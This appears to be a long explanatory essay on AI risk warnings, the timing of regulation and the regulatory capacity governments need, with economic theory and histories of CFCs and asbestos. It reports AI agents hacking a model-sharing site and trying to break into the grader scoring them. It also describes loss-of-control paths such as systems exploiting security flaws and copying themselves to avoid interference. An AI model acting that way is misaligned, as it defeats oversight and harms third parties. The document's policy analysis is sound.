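# Whether warnings about AI come too late, and what regulatory capacity governments would need

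## The warnings, and what "too late" and "regulatory capacity" mean

Since 2023, several of the scientists who developed modern artificial intelligence (AI) have warned governments that it could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large damage from a single cause. Companies already sell AI worldwide, and many people use it every day. The practical question is whether governments can still manage the risks, and what expertise, money, access and legal power they would need to do so. Answers differ partly because people mean different things by "too late" and "regulatory capacity".

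Most of the warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until its output fits the training data and the developer's goals. Laws often define a frontier model by the amount of computing power used to train it. After training, the developer may deploy the model, which means making it available to the public, to customers or to its own staff.

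A hosted model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud provider. Users send it requests over the internet but never hold a copy, so the company can alter it, restrict it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and retrain a copy, and nobody can recall the copies once they are downloaded.

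### Warnings up to 2025

Warnings about AI began before the machines they described existed. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued in the journal Science in 1960 that people may come to understand a fast machine only after it has finished its task, when their criticism no longer has any effect.

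The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in their field, for research on the neural networks that underlie current AI. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the risks (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Later that month both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, as did the chief executives of three leading AI companies. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against the risk of human extinction from AI, quotes the statement, which said that this risk should be a "global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not ask for any particular law or agency.

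*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan for governments and companies. Science published the final version on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. They wrote that society was "already behind schedule" in shifting effort from making AI more powerful to making it safe, and cited estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and they thought decades could be too long for AI.

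Their gravest concern was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Bengio and colleagues described how this could happen. Developers train a system with a reward signal that usually captures only part of what they want, so the system may learn to satisfy the literal specification and miss its purpose. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system may pursue unwanted goals in circumstances it first meets after training. A capable enough system might then gain people's trust, acquire money, exploit security flaws or copy itself across servers to avoid interference. Control could also be lost less visibly, if companies, governments and militaries that fear losing to competitors hand decisions to AI systems and cut back on human checking because it is expensive.

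Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so the paper calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on such a rule. The paper also proposes that developers carry the burden of proof by making "safety cases", as companies in aviation and medical devices already do. In a safety case, the developer identifies the hazards, describes the precautions and presents evidence that the system will not cross specified red lines. The government sets the acceptable level of risk, employs experts to examine the argument, and holds the developer liable if its claims later turn out to be false.

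Until such rules existed, companies were to publish "if-then" commitments stating the specific steps they would take if a model showed a specific dangerous ability. The authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also asked institutions to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

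In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a shorter and much stricter demand from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported doing so.

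### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a 38-page essay that questioned whether human institutions were mature enough for the "almost unimaginable power" they were about to receive, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In April Hinton spoke at a conference in Geneva co-organised by a UN research institute. Okic's *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* reports that he told delegates that if AI was "a very fast car with no steering wheel", regulation must provide one. He added that having no steering is worse than having no brakes on a hill. He wanted AI to be guided towards social ends at least as much as he wanted it slowed down.

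The tone changed after hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that same year. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and Hugging Face is a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. Amodei later said that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" evaluating their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

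On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). By Stanciuc's account, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He made no legislative proposal, but said private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, and conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling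 superintelligence. Three days after Coxon resigned, Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gave similar reasons for leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. In it he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

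Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, for which they would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

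In a radio interview that Wood summarises, Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible and went further, saying it would be foolish to build systems smarter than humans until someone knows how to keep them under control. After a closed meeting at the US Capitol on 16 September, he said perhaps a year was left to set limits, Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

That month, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, a shared system for reporting incidents, and a duty on developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. On 8 October he wrote to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long minimised the arguments of colleagues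 who thought they were building something unsafe. He asked staff at the frontier companies to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort, and asked those who truly put safety first to leave. One of his reasons was that he did not expect sufficient regulation "in time, even while the companies ask for it". Days later he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for public disclosure of AI breaches, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

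On 13 November the leaders of the European Union met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. Hinton and the head of the French AI company Mistral briefed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). Hinton urged caution and warned that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'*). The leaders were also there to build up Europe's own AI industry.

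At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and slow the advance of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", a position at odds with that of the signatories of the 2025 call.

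O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, complained that the people issuing warnings never seem able to name a project or company to shut down. That criticism is fair for the 2023 statement but less so for the warnings of autumn 2026, when Bengio was asking for licences and Amodei for speed limits, although neither named a model that a government should stop.

### Four meanings of "too late"

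Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time a government needs to turn that warning into a rule that is staffed and enforced. A warning comes too late when the response time is longer than the lead time. Both times depend on what the government is trying to do, and people who say "too late" usually have one of four aims in mind.

"Too late" may mean too late to prevent a particular model's release. A warning that comes too late for one model can still be early for the next. Bengio and colleagues observed that developers often discover what a model can do only after deployment, which is why they were dissatisfied with rules under which companies merely report test results shortly before release. Deployment also includes use inside the company, which may begin well before public release.

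It may instead be too late to undo a release. A company can usually withdraw a hosted model by cutting off access, though this does not reverse an attack that has already happened or help businesses that had come to rely on the model. An open-weight release cannot be undone once other people have copies.

In a third, political sense, "too late" means too late to pass a law while the public is paying attention. *Taking control* described a "fleeting window" in 2023, when AI was powerful enough to inspire action, was not yet powerful enough to threaten extinction, and came from only a few companies. Hinton's estimate of a year also fits this sense. But public attention alone does not produce a law. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reported that in early October 2026 calls for regulation were growing while the White House showed little interest.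 By the end of November Amodei could point to some progress, a White House accord that advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but it was not legislation.

Finally, it may be too late to build a competent agency before one is needed. A legislature can create an office in one vote, but the office will spend years hiring people and learning how to examine a model. Of the four aims, building an agency probably needs the earliest warning.

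So the same warning can be late for one purpose and timely for another. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may well be right about laboratory research, but the argument does not apply to governments, which could have used 2023 to recruit staff and draft powers however weak the models were. The warnings of 2023 and 2024 came at a good time for building an agency but a worse time for passing laws, because they described dangers that the public had not yet seen.

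The September 2026 essay is the opposite case. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning came too late to stop the Hugging Face incident and, if he is right, left too little time to build a new agency from nothing. It came at a good time for legislation, because people were alarmed, and early enough to stop the release of models still in training, provided somebody already had the access and authority to do so.

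### Six parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a government's practical ability to see a risk, judge it and act on it. It has six parts: access, expertise, money, legal power, speed and independence.

Officials need access to see how AI systems are being developed. Bengio and colleagues asked for whistleblower protections, incident reporting, registration of key information about frontier systems and their data, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. They wanted external auditors to work on site from the start of development, with "white-box" access, which lets an auditor study a model's internals as well as its answers. They also wanted auditors to be able to fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide some of this access. He compares them to the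 supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Anthropic invited its evaluators, and he wants governments to require its competitors to accept them too.

Officials also need the expertise to interpret what they see. Bengio and colleagues noted that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at something in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one. Somebody has to judge how much weight to give a test that finds no danger. Partly because they doubted that governments could quickly acquire the "immense expertise" for this, they argued for safety cases, which put most of the technical work on the developer. A government would still need people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

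Funding pays for those people and for the computing power to run tests. The 2024 paper argued that oversight institutions would need far more funding and talent than almost any policy plan at the time would have given them.

Legal power is the authority to compel. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy in key social roles, order a halt in response to worrying capabilities, and require security that could withstand hackers working for a state. This power distinguishes a regulator from a testing institute, a public body that evaluates models but usually cannot order changes. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, originally the US AI Safety Institute, are testing institutes. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises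 general-purpose models under a statute, the EU AI Act.

Regulators also need to act quickly, because an agency can have every power it needs and still use it a year after the event. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Within four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. The automatic triggers in the *Science* paper are meant to reduce the delay by having legislators decide in advance how to respond to a dangerous test result, so that no new debate is needed when one occurs.

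Independence means that the people who judge a model do not depend on the company that built it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed the terms of a slowdown. Bengio told the Security Council that the world needs "true scientific independence from the companies". Independence is hard to combine with the other parts of capacity because the companies hold most of the information about frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them. A government that wants access and expertise quickly will be tempted to rely for both on the firms it is supposed to supervise.

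## The theory of when to regulate a new technology

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Much of the later writing on when to regulate a new technology starts from a problem he described in that book.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A government can easily change the course of a technology while it is young, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects then to justify the attempt. Later the effects are plain, but by then firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes Collingridge's description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

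*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a new technology become known late because the technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products and come to depend on them. This is partly true of AI, as Bengio and colleagues observed. But developers can test a model for some dangerous abilities before release, which nobody could have done for the social effects of the motor car.

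Lawyers write about a related "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The pacing problem lengthens the response time, so even a parliament with perfect foresight could still be too slow. Collingridge's dilemma shortens the lead time, and a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still face it, because it would not know what to put in the law.

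Collingridge thought people would inevitably make mistakes, so he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He instead favoured decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. In practice this meant keeping alternatives available, preferring options with low fixed costs, and continuing to monitor a technology after it was established. He was wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

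The frontier AI industry has several of these features, since it depends on very expensive data centres full of specialised chips, but a hosted model is much easier to alter than a reactor. By Collingridge's criteria, the industry may be hard to redirect even when its individual products can be corrected easily.

He also thought competition makes correction harder, because rivals work on improving the same design and stop exploring others. Coxon's account of the AI companies fits this description.

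Genus and Stirling collect several criticisms of Collingridge. One is that he drew too sharp a line between early and late, when much of the steering happens in between, as developers and users work out what a technology is for. This criticism is a fair one for AI, because AI arrives as a series of models, and although it is late to regulate chatbots in general, it is still early for models that haven't been trained yet. Genus and Stirling also complain that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful interests.

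They also doubt that his preference for small steps suits problems that need urgent and sweeping action, such as climate change. This doubt is harder to answer for AI, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still learn from them, and the 2023 statement on extinction was about errors that nobody would survive.

### The value of waiting

Economists have tried to work out how much more cautious a decision-maker should be when a mistake is permanent. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of developing the land now with that of preserving it for good. Arrow and Fisher pointed out that the owner can also wait, learn more and then decide. Developing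 now destroys that option, a loss that the ordinary analysis leaves out. Economists call the value of the information gained by delay the quasi-option value.

The argument applies even to someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting allows someone to learn. Delay gains nothing if further study cannot reduce the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility only lowers the value of acting now, and that acting now may still be the best choice.

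Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. For an AI model, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can withdraw it and how much damage it could do first. Regulating and holding back can both cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on controls and cannot reverse the warming if they hold back. Delaying a useful AI model also causes permanent losses, for instance to patients who die before the model can help find a treatment.

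"Waiting" is also ambiguous. Arrow and Fisher meant postponing the irreversible act, which for AI would usually be releasing a system. Politicians who want to wait for more evidence often mean postponing a rule while releases continue. The theory supports this second kind of waiting only if the rule would be harder to undo than the releases.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a model now or wait one period. Society gains 10 in each of two periods if the model is available, so waiting forgoes 10. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it in either period causes permanent harm of 150. The table also includes a case in which the company can withdraw a dangerous model after one period, limiting the harm to 20.

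| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, harm permanent | 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5 if the company then releases; 0 if it never does | at most 0 |
| Release now, withdraw a dangerous model after one period | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 20) | 17 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve immediate release, because 5 is better than nothing. But waiting is worth 9 if the company learns the truth before release, so the quasi-option value, as the OECD defines it, is 4. If nobody learns anything, the delay only wastes a period. If withdrawal works, immediate release is the best choice. The odds and gains are the same in every row, so the best choice depends on whether the release is reversible and whether anyone learns during the delay.

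Real cases fall between the rows. If testing during the delay never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models, waiting beats immediate release only when the tests catch more than about 71% of dangerous models. A pause without competent testers can therefore be worse than no pause. If withdrawal sometimes fails and the full harm of 150 follows, releasing now still beats waiting to learn for certain whether the model is dangerous, as long as withdrawal works more than a third of the time. Withdrawal also requires that somebody notice the danger within the first period and that the model be hosted.

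The best choice also depends on the probability of danger. If harm is permanent and learning is perfect, the company should release at once when that probability is below about 7%. Between about 7% and 13%, releasing immediately is better than never releasing, but delaying is better still. Above about 13%, immediate release is worse than no release. Two officials who put the risk at 5% and 15% would therefore disagree about what to do even if they agreed on everything else.

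### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from one release to a whole economy. In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage that grows with the technology's abilities. Society learns about the risk only by watching, and the longer no disaster happens, the less likely it seems that one ever will.

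If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − h)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology, where μ is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds the old output that a stuck sector permanently loses to the amount by which damage exceeds the new output, where d is the damage per unit of output. Both amounts are discounted at the interest rate r, and the old and new technologies grow at rates g and h.

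Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage equal to one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors that have switched to the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming would fall from 20% to about 8%. The best policy in this example is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

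So the faster technology should spread more slowly, which sounds backwards. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and partly because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. At an interest rate of 4%, a permanent stream of damage has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount if it grows at 2.6% a year, but 500 times if it grows at 3.8%. Much of the paradox therefore comes from choosing a growth rate just below the interest rate, so the exact number of years is not reliable.

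The finding about private firms is more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early, and the most dangerous uses may come first if they are profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Sector-specific taxes could correct this in principle, but governments will seldom know enough to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the sectors with the largest potential harm until it has proved fairly safe elsewhere.

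Different assumptions would weaken or overturn the case for slow adoption. If the damage is smaller than the output gained, faster growth favours faster adoption. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals harms and wider use reveals them sooner. Under learning by doing, adoption should speed up if it is reversible, and even a planner who expects somewhat more harm than good may want to try the technology to find out. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want a small trial.

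Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction for land. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but a biologist can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting it down. They added that the amount of development needed to get the information matters a great deal. If a little is enough, a small trial is the sensible policy.

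Some AI harms become clear only through use, while others can be tested for before release. Gans's example of the first kind is education, where a laboratory could not show how students and teachers will adapt to generative AI over several years. The ability to help make a biological weapon is of the second kind. Evaluators can look for it before release, though imperfectly, and no one should want to wait until people are harmed to discover it. Gans's argument for speed is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that worry Hinton and Bengio. An article published by Project Syndicate proposes a middle course of running more small experiments while the damage can still be limited and making adoption easier to reverse.

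Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, turn this compromise into a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a system may be released to the public immediately or must begin with a limited trial. After the trial, it decides whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it. They find that this rule does better than a tax on expected harm, because developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are and the regulator cannot observe these beliefs.

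All of these papers are about release or adoption, so they don't cover the damage a system can do from inside the company that built it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that has not adopted the new technology suffers no damage from it. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and they did not need Hugging Face to adopt them first. Slow adoption offers little protection against this kind of damage.

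### Resilience, prohibition or triggers

Proposals for AI differ largely in what they assume about reversibility and learning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be time to learn and to reverse mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that methods can improve suddenly, but people and organisations take decades to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners had redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

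Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One cautionary case is a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Measures to build it include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattack and more technical expertise in government. They also recommend, more cautiously, competition and open-weight models, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

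AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the essay's claims, including that diffusion is slow and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The strongest objection, however, applies even if diffusion is slow. The economy may need decades to reorganise around AI, but an attacker, or an AI that escapes its operators' control, needs only one working system. The Hugging Face incident involved a single company's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it did minimal economic damage, which is what a resilient society should aim for. That answer is fair for attacks of that size, but it does not cover the much larger swarm Amodei fears, and open-weight releases made in the meantime would limit any later change of course.

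People who want to prohibit superintelligence start from the opposite assumption, that there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training would probably leave a superintelligence with goals that nobody intended, and that it would be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. They want an international ban because they believe there would be no second chance after a failure. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. *Taking control*, which he co-wrote, proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one system.

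If the permanent harm in the worked example rises from 150 to 1,500 and nothing else changes, immediate release is worth −130. Waiting and testing is then better than never releasing only if the tests catch at least about 94% of dangerous models, and extinction would be far worse than a harm of 1,500. When the harm is this large and the tests are weak, never releasing is the best choice even if nobody learns anything from the delay.

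The example has only one developer, but a ban has to hold for everyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would need unprecedented international coordination and increasingly harsh measures. A partial ban might give an advantage to whoever ignores it. It would also leave only a few companies with the deep access to advanced models that safety research needs. Narayanan and Kapoor return to the drawbacks of drastic measures in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to Downes, an education writer who disagrees with them, they object that such measures restrict people because of anticipated harm, limit the freedom of those not directly responsible for it, and bypass normal government processes.

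These objections weaken the case for a ban that only a few countries would observe, but they do much less to weaken the claim that superintelligence would be fatal. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that, the difficulty of enforcing a ban is a reason to start working on enforcement early.

Rules with triggers, like the automatic policies that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2023, are an attempt to avoid choosing between these forecasts. If no model ever shows the stated ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the rule imposes little burden. Triggers are also a neat response to Collingridge's dilemma, because the legislature acts while change is still easy and the restrictions take effect only once there is evidence.

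*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns, however, that complex systems may reveal their risks only after intervention has become more costly or less effective. It suggests that regulators should sometimes act on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, before they have a precise estimate of the risk. Regulators would then have to set the trigger some way below the level of real danger and accept some false alarms, which companies will resent. Somebody also has to choose the right abilities to test for in advance, which brings back the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. And a trigger does nothing if only the company holding the model is checking for those abilities, or if the agency that should respond has no staff.

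*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, starts from this last problem. Its premises include a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do. The institutions to govern them will take years to build, so society has to start building them before those abilities appear.

Of the three approaches, triggers require the least agreement about the future, so they are the most promising basis for a law, but they also depend the most on good measurement. Building expertise inside government is easier to defend because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, it would help however AI develops. A ban would need inspectors, and a trigger would need people who can tell when a model has reached it.

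### What only evidence can settle

Theory cannot supply the 10% used in the worked example. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, so they can easily fall on both sides of the 7% threshold at which the best decision changed from releasing at once to waiting.

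Other quantities are easier to study. Researchers can measure how often tests find a dangerous ability they already know a model has, and companies can find out how quickly they can withdraw a model. The record of earlier technologies shows how long governments took to act on a warning, and measurements of AI progress give some idea of how long they have this time. A government that cannot agree on the probability of disaster can still pay for better tests and require companies to be able to withdraw their models. In the example, better tests make waiting more valuable, and reliable withdrawal makes immediate release safer. Costs aside, neither measure makes the best available result worse, though neither improves it at every probability of disaster.

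## Earlier scientific warnings and how long governments took to act

The best-known collection of histories on this subject is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), by the European Environment Agency, which supplies the EU with environmental information. The report covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos, overfishing and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A longer second volume (2013) added leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, along with newer technologies whose harm was still disputed.

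For the 2001 volume, the editors picked well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what governments and others did or failed to do, what losses resulted, and what future decision-makers could learn. Most of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and the European Environment Agency pointed out such connections to readers. People like Farman know these histories best, but they are also the most likely to think others should have listened sooner. In 2013 the editors took advice on topics from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and an academy of occupational health experts, and sent the case studies out for peer review.

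The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from the first volume, including paying for long-term monitoring, comparing a technology with its alternatives, keeping regulators independent of interested parties, and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" without waiting for proof. The agency accepted that some harm came from ignorance. For example, nobody knew before 1974 that spray cans could damage the ozone layer. In most cases, though, somebody did know, and the agency concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The 2013 volume criticized business more directly. In its nine histories of health hazards, the evidence had been more than sufficient for much earlier action, and the companies were slow to act and sometimes obstructive.

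### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They based this prediction on chemistry, before anyone had observed the loss. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols three or four years later, in 1977 according to the European Environment Agency or 1978 according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. The European Community settled for a voluntary limit on production in 1979. In March 1985, 20 countries signed a convention to protect the ozone layer, but it did not require any cuts.

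Later that year the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole over Antarctica, where ozone was 60% lower than before for part of the year. As Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* recounts, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFC emissions by 1999, and in 1992 they decided to end production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Governments signed the Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole. They also agreed to review the limits regularly as the science developed, so they could tighten them without negotiating a new treaty.

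DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had about a quarter of the market and had long resisted regulation. According to Dialogue Earth, it had identified a replacement in 1976 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol. By then it supported regulation, and the head of its CFC division spoke of a billion-pound market.

Countries have since phased out almost 99% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. Action since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a UN estimate cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). But CFCs linger for decades, and Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* put full recovery as late as the end of this century. The UN's 2022 assessment projected an earlier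 recovery, to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now doing more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked the patient's story. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the health risk.

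British officials first studied asbestos workers in 1930. A quarter of the 363 workers they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and so did two thirds of those employed for 20 years or more. The government issued the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The rules also did not cover people who worked with finished asbestos products, such as insulation workers, who were at even greater risk than factory staff. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with long exposure developed lung cancer at ten times the normal rate, and he published the finding although company directors tried to suppress it. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months' exposure but takes about 40 years to appear.

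Britain banned asbestos in 1999, and the EU gave its members until 2005 to do the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned the remaining uses only in March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

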